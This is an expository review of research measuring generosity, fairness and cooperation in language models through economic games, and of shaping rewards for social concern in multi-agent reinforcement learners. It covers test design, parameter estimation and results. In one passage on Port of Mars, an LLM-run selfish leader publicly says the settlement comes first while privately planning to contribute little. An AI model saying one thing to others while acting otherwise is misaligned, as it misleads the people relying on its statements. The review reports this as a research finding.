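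A fixed angle can't explain the equal split. When each dollar given up becomes a dollar for the recipient, maximising the weighted sum of payoffs means keeping everything if the angle is below 45 degrees and giving everything away if it is above. Giving half fits inequality aversion or a norm of sharing.

Cook and colleagues fitted a formula for inequality aversion to the offers and concluded that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do. The offers do suggest that the models dislike being ahead enough to make offering half their best choice, but not how much they dislike it. The formula has three unknowns: the dislike of being ahead, the dislike of being behind and the amount of random noise. In this game, the offers can be used to estimate only two things, how quickly offers become less frequent below half and how quickly they do so above half. A moderate dislike of inequality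 with little noise would produce the same pattern as a strong dislike with more noise.

The wording of their dictator game may also have made some models more generous. The recipient could reject the offer, but the dictator then kept everything, so a rejection could not reduce the dictator's payoff. Some models seem to have confused this with the ultimatum game, in which a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%.

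### Who is playing, and what the game is called

Cook and colleagues found that several models gave far more as the dictator than they recommended when advising one. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% but gave about 45% as a player. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended about 6%. It gave about 29% when the prompt addressed it as a participant, and about 51% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then told it to take the dictator's role.

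A model can consistently be generous with its own share and careful with a client's, since it may have no right to give away the client's money. But for anyone who sends an agent to bargain, the figure from the adviser's role is more relevant, and a test that puts the model in the player's role could badly overestimate what the agent would concede.

When Cook and colleagues presented the dictator game as a currency trade, the models moved towards keeping everything. In this version, a trader may offer a discount to an institutional buyer, and gets the full price if the buyer refuses. A selfish player's best choice is the same in both versions. Concern for the other party's payoff ought to carry over, unless the model cares less about an institution than about a person, but a norm of sharing applies much less between traders. The models' written reasoning suggests that the original wording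 led them to draw on published research about the game more than the trading version did, which is another possible explanation for the change.

Personas had little effect on most models in the same study. The choice among sixty fictional characters explained no more than 6% of the variation in offers for every model tested except Gemma 3, for which it explained about two-thirds.

System prompts can change how generous a model is. *Benevolent Dictators?* compared short instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant" with long system prompts from real products. The short instructions had little effect on most models. The prompts from DeepSeek and Grok made several models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect. A developer who writes a system prompt for some other purpose could therefore change how an agent shares money.

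Some models also react to changes in wording that don't affect the meaning. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the prompt offered it "BTC" than when it offered "Bitcoin", while Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness before the game raised giving in models that reasoned before answering, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on models that didn't.

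Other changes affect models much as they affect people. In Ma's study, eight of ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet after the game, and most gave more to friends. Most also transferred less when they could take money from the recipient. This resembles List's result with people, but Ma measured the average transfer, which falls when some players take money even if everyone else gives as much as before.

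### Offers that the other side can refuse

In the ultimatum game, a proposer has to consider that the responder may reject the offer. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models as proposers, with sums from $10 to $10,000, and also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder. The averages below combine all sums and partners, and include both cases where the model played for itself and cases where it advised a user.

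| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

All six models offered more, on average, than they would have demanded themselves. The reasons they wrote mostly concern the risk of rejection, so the higher offers may not reflect generosity. Mistral 7B recommended that a user keep $1 and offer $9 to another AI model so that the user would be sure to get something, which is poor bargaining rather than concern for the other side.

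Low offers can also be bad bargaining. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that GPT-5 mini recommended offering about 3.5% when a user had $10 to divide with another person. People often reject offers that low, which would leave the user with nothing. GPT-5 mini's explanation for one such offer was that a rational responder should accept any positive amount.

The model's role also mattered here. When dividing $10 with an AI responder, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of the money when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a user. DeepSeek offered 27 percentage points more to a person than to an AI, while Gemma 3 offered 24 points less.

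Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered Llama 3.2's offers by 13 points and DeepSeek's by 5, but raised Gemma 3's by 6 and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. Evidence from the dictator game is just as mixed. Cook and colleagues found that the size of the sum hardly mattered, and Ma found effects in both directions, even within the same family of models. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to become less generous as the sum grows.

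### Designing a test for a model

A tester should shuffle the options, but shuffling alone doesn't remove a model's habit of choosing by position. On the slider, a model that always picks the first option averages 22.6 degrees over the two orders. Random answers give the same average, which could be mistaken for mild concern for others. The tester therefore has to report the difference between the two orders as well as the average.

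Consistency checks can distinguish a preference from a habit or a mistake. The slider's own transitivity check needs no extra data. Another check is to change the price of giving, as *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does with a dictator game in which the recipient gets only 25 cents for every dollar the model gives up. A model maximizing the weighted sum would then give only if its angle were above 76 degrees. A model that gives half in both this game and the standard version is probably following a rule about halves or failing to account for the change.

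Comprehension questions are also useful, but discarding the answers of models that fail them can distort the results. Ma kept only the trials in which the model had calculated both players' payoffs correctly, which were 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Readers need to know how many answers a study discarded for each model.

Several wordings are worth more than many repetitions of one. If a tester uses W wordings and runs each R times, the standard error of the average angle is

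√(b² / W + s² / (W × R))

where b is the standard deviation between wordings and s is the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. Suppose b is 8 degrees and s is 6. A hundred runs of a single wording leave a standard error of 8.0 degrees, because repetition does nothing to reduce the first term. Ten runs of each of ten wordings, the design that *Benevolent Dictators?* uses, bring it down to 2.6 degrees with the same number of answers.

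The tester should report b and s separately, since a model that answers at random and a model whose answers depend on the wording can have the same overall spread. The formula also assumes that all the wordings ask the same question. Changing "BTC" to "Bitcoin" keeps the question the same, but changing a participant into an expert makes it a different question. Averaging GPT-5.4's self-interested and prosocial scores would therefore give an angle that describes neither its own choices nor its predictions about people.

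## Whether test answers predict how language models play

Even a well-designed test only measures how a language model divides points when nobody can respond. To find out whether the model gives others' payoffs the same weight in a game, researchers have to estimate that weight from its moves. Several motives can lead to the same move.

### One contribution, several explanations

Suppose two players get 10 tokens each per round and can contribute any number of them to a public good. Each token contributed gives both players 0.6 of a token, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.6. In a single round, an agent that maximizes the weighted sum contributes only if w, its weight on the partner's payoff, is above 0.4.

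If the game has a second round and the partner copies the agent's previous contribution, each token the agent contributes in the first round lowers its payoff by 0.4 immediately and raises it by 0.6 in the second. A completely selfish agent that looks ahead will contribute all ten tokens in the first round and none in the second, when the partner can no longer reciprocate. A tester who saw only the first round could mistake this agent for a generous one.

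Low contributions are ambiguous too. If the partner copies only half of the agent's contribution, each token the agent contributes brings back 0.3 in the second round, so the agent loses 0.1 overall and the partner gains 0.4. An agent that looks ahead now contributes if w is above 0.2, while one that considers only the current round still needs a w above 0.4. An agent that contributes nothing may therefore have a weight of 0.1 and plan well, or have a weight of 0.3 and ignore the second round. The tester can distinguish these cases with a one-round game in which each token costs the payer 0.2 and gives the partner 0.8. Because there is no later round to plan for, the threshold is 0.2 for both agents, and only the one with a weight of 0.3 contributes.

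Abels and colleagues apply this idea on a large scale, fitting preferences and decision-making habits to many decisions made under different conditions.

### From preferences to probabilities

Their utility function extends the weighted sum:

U = m × [(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff] − q × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + e × environmental outcome

Here w is the same weight as before, which Abels and colleagues call altruism. The other parameters weight money (m), the gap between the two payoffs (q) and the environment (e). q is positive if the agent dislikes gaps and negative if it likes them. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1, so only their proportions matter. An agent whose e is twice its m would give up two tokens of payoff for one unit of environmental benefit.

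To turn utilities into choices, the method first gives each possible action a value, which is the utility the agent can expect if it takes that action and then plays as well as possible. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rounds. In a share ω of decisions, the agent ignores later rounds.

The agent usually chooses actions with higher values, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the agent's precision. Values are in units of ten tokens, so for an agent that cares only about money, an action worth half a token more is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen when β is 20. A repetition term makes the agent's previous action more or less likely than its value would justify. Finally, in a share ε of decisions, the agent lapses and picks at random among the 11 possible actions, from 0 to 10 tokens:

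P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(looking ahead) + ω × P(this round only)] + ε / 11

Abels and colleagues estimate all these parameters together by Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, a judgement of how plausible each combination of parameters is before any data, and update it after every observed choice. If one combination gave the observed contribution a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, the plausibility of the first relative to the second triples. When low concern and short planning explain the choices equally well, both remain plausible and the estimate of w stays uncertain.

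Under the prior, all values of w are equally likely, but agents are expected to ignore the future in only about 20% of decisions. If the data don't show which explanation is right, the method will therefore tend to attribute a low contribution to low concern.

### Three dilemmas and fifteen tests

Abels and colleagues studied three open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three social dilemmas. One was a public goods game like the example above. In the collective-risk dilemma, players may lose part of what they kept if their total contributions fall below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, players draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much.

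Every game also had an environmental outcome, which the prompt reported separately from the players' earnings. In some public goods scenarios, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment.

Each game had 500 scenarios, which lasted one to five rounds and varied in starting wealth, returns and stakes. The model's partner was a script that followed a rule, such as always contributing the same amount, copying the model's last move, or punishing low contributions for one round. The prompt included the script's rule. The researchers ran 100 of the scenarios ten times each to measure how much choices varied, and ran the other 400 once.

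The same models also took 15 elicitation tests. Six, including the slider measure and the Equality Equivalence Test, were about sharing with another person, and nine were about environmental causes. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these answers but kept only two of the decision-making habits, precision and lapses, because the tests have no later rounds.

### Generous in tests, selfish in games

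Without a persona prompt, all three models weighted their own payoff and the other person's about equally in the tests (a w of about 0.5, or an angle of 45 degrees), but w was close to zero in all three games. The weight on the environment was high in the tests and much lower in the games. The weight on inequality was near zero in both.

The tests and the games could produce different estimates but similar predictions. To check, Abels and colleagues used the fits from the tests to predict play in the final round of each game. In every game, all three models kept more for themselves than predicted, and the gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. Poor planning over several rounds can't explain the gap, because a final round has no later rounds to plan for.

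The partner often did well even though the models gave its payoff almost no weight. Suppose that in the collective-risk dilemma each player starts with 10 tokens, the partner contributes 5, the threshold is 10, and missing it carries a 90% risk of losing everything kept. A selfish player that contributes 5 is certain to keep the other 5, but if it contributes nothing, it has only a 10% chance of keeping its 10. It therefore contributes, which also protects the partner. A tester who counted cooperative moves would attribute this one to concern for others, although self-interest is enough to explain it.

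Abels and colleagues suggest that tests of isolated decisions may reveal different preferences from those that guide a model in strategic interactions. But the tests and games also differed in who benefited. In the sharing tests, the other party was a passive recipient, and in the environmental tests, the money went to a non-profit or paid to retire emission permits. In the games, the partner followed a stated mechanical rule, and the environmental benefit was counted in experimental units. A model might reasonably care less about a script and an abstract score than about a person and a real cause. Testers could check this by describing the recipient in a sharing test the same way as the partner in the games.

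### From one game to another

Estimates from one game were a better guide to other games. Abels and colleagues used persona prompts to tell the models what to value, then estimated weights for each combination of model and persona separately in each game. Weights estimated in one game correlated with those in another about as strongly as the weights given in the prompts did, and sometimes more strongly.

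They then used the complete fit from one game, including both preferences and decision-making habits, to predict choices in another. Their benchmark was an agent that perfectly pursued the instructed preferences. The transferred fit usually predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as the benchmark did, and it beat the benchmark in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It did slightly worse than the benchmark for Qwen when transferred to the common-pool game, and for Muse when transferred from the common-pool game to the public goods game.

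The transferred fit always gave the observed choices a higher likelihood than the benchmark did. This result is less impressive because the benchmark gives almost no probability to any action except the one it rates most likely, so it scores very badly whenever a model chooses a different action.

The collective-risk dilemma predicted each of the other games better than those games predicted one another. Abels and colleagues suggest this may be because the dilemma combines the personal cost of contributing with the threat of a shared loss.

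These results do not show that language models have stable preferences of their own. Both games included the persona prompt, so a model could behave consistently just by following the same instructions twice. The transferred fit also included decision-making habits, such as repeating moves or choosing erratically, which may explain some of its success. Transferring only the preferences would be a stricter test of their stability.

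The tests predicted differences in altruism between personas fairly well. For Gemma and Qwen, altruism estimated from the tests correlated strongly with altruism in the games, as did estimates from another game. Estimates from another game had the clearest advantage over the tests in predicting the weights on money and the environment. But tests that rank an altruistic persona above a selfish one can greatly overestimate how much an uninstructed model would concede.

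### Playing with an assigned weight

The 24 personas covered combinations of concern for oneself, others, equality, inequality and the environment, including one that cared about none of these. Abels and colleagues compared the weights described in the prompts with the weights they estimated from choices.

| Instructed weight | Average estimate in games | Average estimate in tests |
|---|---|---|
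| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Liking for inequality 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Money 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The models followed extreme instructions well, but personas meant to give money a third of the weight played the games almost the same way as those meant to give it half. A user who wants a slightly more generous agent may therefore see no change.

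Even an extreme instruction didn't always produce a high estimated weight. Models given the purely environmental persona had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Abels and colleagues can't say whether the models failed to turn the instruction into suitable moves, the game gave too little information to estimate the weight, or their formula fit the choices poorly.

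The departures from the instructions were at least systematic. Within each game, the researchers predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the fitting. Fitting both preferences and decision-making habits gave better predictions than assuming the instructed preferences and fitting only the habits. It also gave better predictions than assuming nearly perfect decisions and fitting only the preferences.

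The prompts made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. The altruistic persona's prompt instructs the model to ignore its own payoff and choose whatever leaves others materially best off. This nearly states the utility function in words, so recovering a weight of 0.93 mainly shows that the models can follow such a rule in several games.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* tested assigned angles in Port of Mars, a game less common in training data, in which five players collect points while maintaining a settlement they all depend on. The researchers explained social value orientation to players run by Gemini 1.5 Flash and assigned them angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. The player at −15 degrees spent about 3 units of time per round on the settlement and finished with 10 points on average, while the player at 60 degrees spent about 7 and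 finished with 4. When players could take points at the settlement's expense, the −15-degree player did so 60% of the time and the 60-degree player 20%, although the pattern was uneven at the angles in between.

The players' statements poorly predicted their actions. As leader, the −15-degree player told the others that the settlement's health came first, while privately planning to contribute as little as possible. A tester who read only the public discussion would have overestimated its concern for the group. The settlement survived less often when players with high angles led. The researchers suggest that those players already contributed nearly as much as they could, whereas selfish leaders got others to contribute more.

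In *Beyond Self-Interest*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agents that monitor their own orientation during a simulation. Each agent estimates how satisfied it and others are, and calculates an angle from the ratio of the two. It then chooses the activity that satisfies it most while keeping the angle within a range assigned to its personality. The angles stayed within their ranges throughout the simulations, but the selection rule is designed to produce that result.

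This angle also differs from a slider score because an agent that is dissatisfied among satisfied colleagues has a high angle even if it has done nothing for them. The calculation adds a constant to keep both satisfaction scores positive, so the angle can't be negative and can't represent a wish to see others lose. Even with orientations controlled in this way, behaviour depended on the setting. When all agents were altruistic, 15% of their actions were cooperative in a shared dormitory, compared with 56% in a class election.

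Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, looked for prompts that would make a model predict people's choices in new games. A prompt that fits one game may fail in another. In their example, people in a dictator game give between $6 and $9 out of $20. A prompt to pick a random number from 6 to 9 fits these gifts perfectly but makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. A prompt to be "self-interested but fair" could apply to both games. For allocation games, they wrote numerical preference weights into a prompt and fitted them to existing human data. The resulting agents predicted the choices of new participants in new games substantially better than the same model without such a prompt.

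Their largest experiment tested strategic reasoning rather than generosity. They tuned a mixture of prompts describing different depths of reasoning on one game, then tested it on 1,500 games sampled from 883,320. On average, the tuned agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the unprompted model did, but only 1.22 times as much as guessing evenly among the options would. Both studies support the idea that a well-chosen description of how someone decides can help a model predict choices in new games. But they tested how well a model predicts people, which may be only weakly related to how it plays for itself.

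### What the model expects of its partner

Abels and colleagues disclosed the partner's rule so that they wouldn't have to guess what the models expected. Agents outside the laboratory rarely know their partner's rule, and a tester who is wrong about what they expect can misjudge their preferences. In the earlier collective-risk example, a player that expects its partner to pay all 10 tokens doesn't need to pay anything. A tester who thinks the player expects only 5 would see paying nothing as a costly mistake or as spite.

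In the trust game, sending the same amount can be evidence of very different levels of concern, depending on what the trustor expects back. Suppose a trustor sends $1, which the experimenter triples. If the trustor expects to get back 37% of the tripled amount, the human average, it expects $1.11 and can profit without caring about the trustee. If it expects 30%, it loses 10 cents while the trustee gains $2.10, so a weight of 0.05 on the trustee's payoff is enough to justify sending the money. If it expects nothing back, it needs a weight above 0.25.

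Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, developed a way to measure how much models expect trustees to return. They showed a model the results of five earlier trust games and asked what fraction the next trustee would return. They then used its answer to generate five new results, showed it those, and repeated the process 30 times. The starting results gradually lose their influence, and the answers settle into a distribution that reflects what the model expects without evidence. Among 20 models, GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to human behaviour, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected trustees to return less.

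To check the method, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play as the trustee after seeing one earlier game. When a statistical model started from GPT-4.1's measured expectations, its predictions correlated with GPT-4.1's actual returns at 0.82. The correlation was 0.79 when the model started by assuming that every fraction was equally likely, so the measured expectations added only a little.

This check also doesn't separate beliefs from preferences. A trustee moves last and doesn't need to predict anyone's response, so a link between what it expects other trustees to return and what it returns itself looks more like norm-following. To separate the two, researchers could first measure how much a model expects trustees to return, then use that to interpret how much it sends as a trustor.

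*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper, also proposes measuring people's beliefs about their partners' preferences, so that researchers can estimate people's concern for others separately from their confidence in those beliefs. It argues that concern alone does not produce cooperation. In its model, players who are only weakly altruistic on average can still cooperate because of their beliefs about one another, but cooperation can collapse if they become too unsure of those beliefs, even if the beliefs are correct.

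### Motives outside the formula

The utility function that Abels and colleagues used cannot fully represent spite. In their formula, the agent's weight on the partner's payoff, relative to its weight on money, is w + q/m when the agent is ahead and w − q/m when it is behind. These weights add up to 2w, and the fit doesn't allow w to be negative, so they can't both be negative. The function can therefore represent an agent that wants its partner to lose when it is ahead or when it is behind, but not in both positions, as the Equality Equivalence Test requires of a spiteful person. A mildly spiteful model would probably get an estimate of w near zero. The uninstructed models' near-zero estimates are therefore good evidence that they gave little positive weight to their partners' payoffs, but don't rule out mild spite.

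The formula also leaves out reciprocity. Some scripted partners copy or punish the model's moves, and if the model rewarded a partner for being kind, that behaviour would show up in the fit as altruism, planning or noise. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their function restricts the motives they can detect, and that fitting everything together does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making habits. They also used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they could not test how much the wording affects their estimates.

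All three models have around 30 billion parameters and are much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. Size may matter less than which company trained them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varied 48-fold between models, and that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. In that study, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Abels and colleagues' three models come from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so the results may not apply to agents built on models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

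## Building concern for others into the reward of simulated agents

Researchers who train small reinforcement learners choose how much weight the reward gives to others' payoffs. It is harder to tell whether the trained agent has a general concern for others or has only learned to earn one reward in one game.

### Changing the reward

A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions using a policy, a neural network that takes in what the agent can see and gives each possible action a probability. After each action, the game returns a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Reward shaping changes the reward that the algorithm receives without changing the game.

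Most of the experiments use versions of two games. In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and an empty patch never recovers. A player who eats the last apple in a patch gains one point and destroys a supply that everyone could have used. In some versions, a player can also give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

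The simplest shaped reward is the weighted sum introduced at the start, with the other players' average in place of a single partner's payoff:

U = cos(θ) × r + sin(θ) × r̄

Here r is the agent's reward from the game, r̄ is the other players' average reward, θ is the angle the researcher chooses, and U is the reward used in training. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent called reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so U = s × r + (1 − s) × r̄.

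The same angle means something different in a group than in a pair. If all n players share their rewards equally, then s = 1/n and the tangent of the angle is n − 1, so the angle is 45 degrees for two players and 76 degrees for five. In a group of five, an agent at 45 degrees counts each other player's reward only a quarter as much as its own, so high angles in these experiments reflect less altruism than they seem to.

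### Penalising inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the economists' formula for inequality aversion to games that unfold over time:

U = r − [α / (n − 1)] × Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − [β / (n − 1)] × Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other players j. As before, α is the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. The agent's recent earnings are e, and player j's are eⱼ. At each step, the previous value of e is multiplied by γλ, the product of two constant settings, and the new reward is added. Without this running total, every apple would count as an inequality, because players rarely pick apples at the same moment.

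Disliking being ahead and disliking being behind helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with a dislike of being ahead learned to keep the river clean, though two of them did most of the cleaning. A dislike of being behind did not help in that game. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind was enough to protect the apples, because it fined players who took too many, but the group lost a great deal of reward to those fines.

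The Harvest agent's reward goes up when players who are ahead of it lose points. This is the malevolent half of inequality aversion, so it would be odd to call the agent considerate. Hughes and colleagues show this more directly in a small two-player game, where agents that disliked being behind pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, even though they gained nothing by it. In a version of the dictator game, agents that disliked being ahead gave apples away, leaving fewer for themselves. The inequality term was part of the reward in these games too, so the results show what the term does while it is present, but not that an agent carries a preference from one game to another.

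In another experiment, Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality signal, and its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalty works partly by helping agents learn that overharvesting is harmful. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so the connection is hard to learn by trial and error. A prompt penalty can teach an agent to leave apples alone even if the agent does not represent anyone else's interests.

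### Aiming for an angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took social value orientation as their model but did not use a weighted sum. They first calculate the reward angle that the agent observes:

θ(R) = arctan(r̄ / r)

They then subtract a penalty for its distance from a target angle:

U = r − w × |θ(target) − θ(R)|

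R stands for the rewards of the whole group, and r and r̄ have the same meanings as before, though McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards over time. Here w is the strength of the penalty, whereas in earlier formulas it was the weight on others' payoffs.

Suppose the agent's own reward is 4, the others' average is 1, the target is 45 degrees and the penalty weight w is 0.2. The observed angle is arctan(1/4), or 14.0 degrees, which is 31.0 degrees from the target. The penalty is 0.2 × 31.0 = 6.2, so U is 4 − 6.2 = −2.2. The table compares this result with other outcomes and with the weighted sum at 45 degrees.

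| Own reward, others' average | Observed angle | Penalty | U with the penalty | Weighted sum at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 14.0° | 6.2 | −2.2 | 3.5 |
| 1, 1 | 45.0° | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4, 4 | 45.0° | 0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 4, 8 | 63.4° | 3.7 | 0.3 | 8.5 |

Rewards of (1, 1) and (4, 4) incur the same penalty, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. The agent still prefers (4, 4), but only because its own reward is higher. An agent at (4, 1) can raise its U from −2.2 to 1 by throwing away 3 points of its own reward, which removes the penalty but helps nobody. An agent at (4, 4) would lose U if the others' average reward rose to 8 while its own stayed the same. The label "prosocial" for a 45-degree target is therefore misleading, since the agent has a reason to prevent other players from getting ahead.

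The strength of these incentives depends on the unit of the angle, which McKee and colleagues don't state. In radians, the first penalty is only 0.108 and U is 3.89. If the agent cut its own reward from 4 to 1, it would still remove the penalty, but this would no longer raise U.

### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around an average with a standard deviation of 5.6 to 11.3 degrees. The table gives the group's total return and an equality score, which is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one player earns everything.

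| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot but shared it unequally. Most of them worked for the group while a few ate the apples. This follows from the formula, because an agent with a 90-degree target escapes the penalty by earning nothing while others earn something, so some agents have to earn rewards.

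Mixed populations had significantly higher median returns in both games, and McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity produces more general policies. The comparison is weaker than it looks because two-thirds of the uniform populations had targets of 0 or 45 degrees, which failed in Cleanup whether or not the population was mixed, and no uniform population had a target of 75 degrees. At 45 degrees, the only average that both kinds of population shared, mixing raised the Cleanup return from 1 to 6. Most of the mixed populations' success at 75 degrees could come from the high average. A wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. The agents also met only members of their own population, so a high median doesn't show how they would treat strangers.

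In one mixed population per game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often spared the last apple in a patch. The targets clearly affected behaviour, but agents tended to act somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. Even in the training game, then, the target in an agent's reward is not a measure of how selfishly it acts.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the other player's reward with a preference for equality in one formula:

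U = [a × (own return)^ρ + (1 − a) × (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A return is the total future reward, a is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls how much imbalance matters. When ρ is 1, the formula is the weighted sum. When a and ρ are both 0.5, it gives 2.25 for returns of (4, 1), 2.5 for (2.5, 2.5) and 4 for (4, 4). Unlike the angle penalty, the formula favours both equality and higher returns for everyone.

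In a two-player version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine out of ten runs with the combined reward. Both learned to clean in two runs with inequality aversion and in none with fully shared rewards, because one agent always cleaned while the other picked apples. Agents with the combined reward also earned the most, 0.31 points per step for the pair, compared with 0.18 with shared rewards and 0.14 with inequality aversion. When cleaning was reliable, both agents cleaned in only six out of ten runs. Wei and colleagues did not test their agents with unfamiliar partners.

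Researchers usually choose the strength of a shaped reward by trying several values and keeping the one that works best in that game. McKee and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup because those values gave altruistic populations the highest returns. A weight tuned for one game's returns may have little to do with how much concern is appropriate elsewhere. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) instead uses a weight estimated from existing data. In its game, one agent chooses between a safe and a risky option on behalf of a pair, and the penalty for the partner's shortfall has a weight of 1.118.

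### The same angle in nine games

Agents train at least 50 times faster in SocialJax, the suite Guo and colleagues built, than in an older suite called Melting Pot, so it is practical to try the same reward in many games. Guo and colleagues used the angle penalty in nine games. In Coins, each of two players has a colour, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses points. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when a player gives them away.

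| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest, open map | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

With a target of 45 degrees, agents achieve nearly everything in Coins and almost nothing in Gift Refinement. Guo and colleagues say that the group's return increases with the angle, but in all three versions of Harvest it first falls slightly. As with the thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma, a tester who watched an agent in one of these games could not predict how it would behave in the others, even if they knew its target.

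The amount of sharing needed under reward exchange also varied by game. Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest weight on every other player's reward, relative to the agent's own, that came within 5% of the best result. It was a quarter in a mining game, a half in Coins and Cleanup, and one (full sharing) in open Harvest and Gift Refinement. More sharing could also lower earnings. Cleanup groups earned 1,780 at a weight of a half but only 970 with full sharing. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and it can profit from others' work while doing none.

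Cleanup also shows why it matters whether agents are trained to reach a particular distribution of rewards or to increase welfare. The return was 1,260 when agents counted each other player's reward a quarter as much as their own, and 51 when they were given the 45-degree target. A group in which nobody cleans and nobody eats is perfectly equal, so rewarding equality gives agents little reason to clean. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, because Guo and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength at 90 degrees and not at 45.

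### Playing with strangers

All of these returns come from agents playing with the partners they trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests agents with partners they have never met. Agents first train together in a game. Then, without further training, they play the same game with some or all of their partners replaced by agents that were trained with other reward functions to cooperate, defect, retaliate and so on. The paper includes 21 games and about 85 such tests.

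Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that received the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. In Stag Hunt, where two players do best if both take a risky cooperative option, two of the three prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts during training, but when playing with strangers they scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The exception was Cleanup, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

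These scores count only the tested agents' own earnings. An altruist among defectors ought to earn little, so a low score doesn't show that it has stopped caring about others. The strangers usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents. In Chicken, where each player wants to be the one who doesn't give way, the strangers earned far more, though their earnings were slightly less equal. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games, which the prosocial agents had failed to learn properly.

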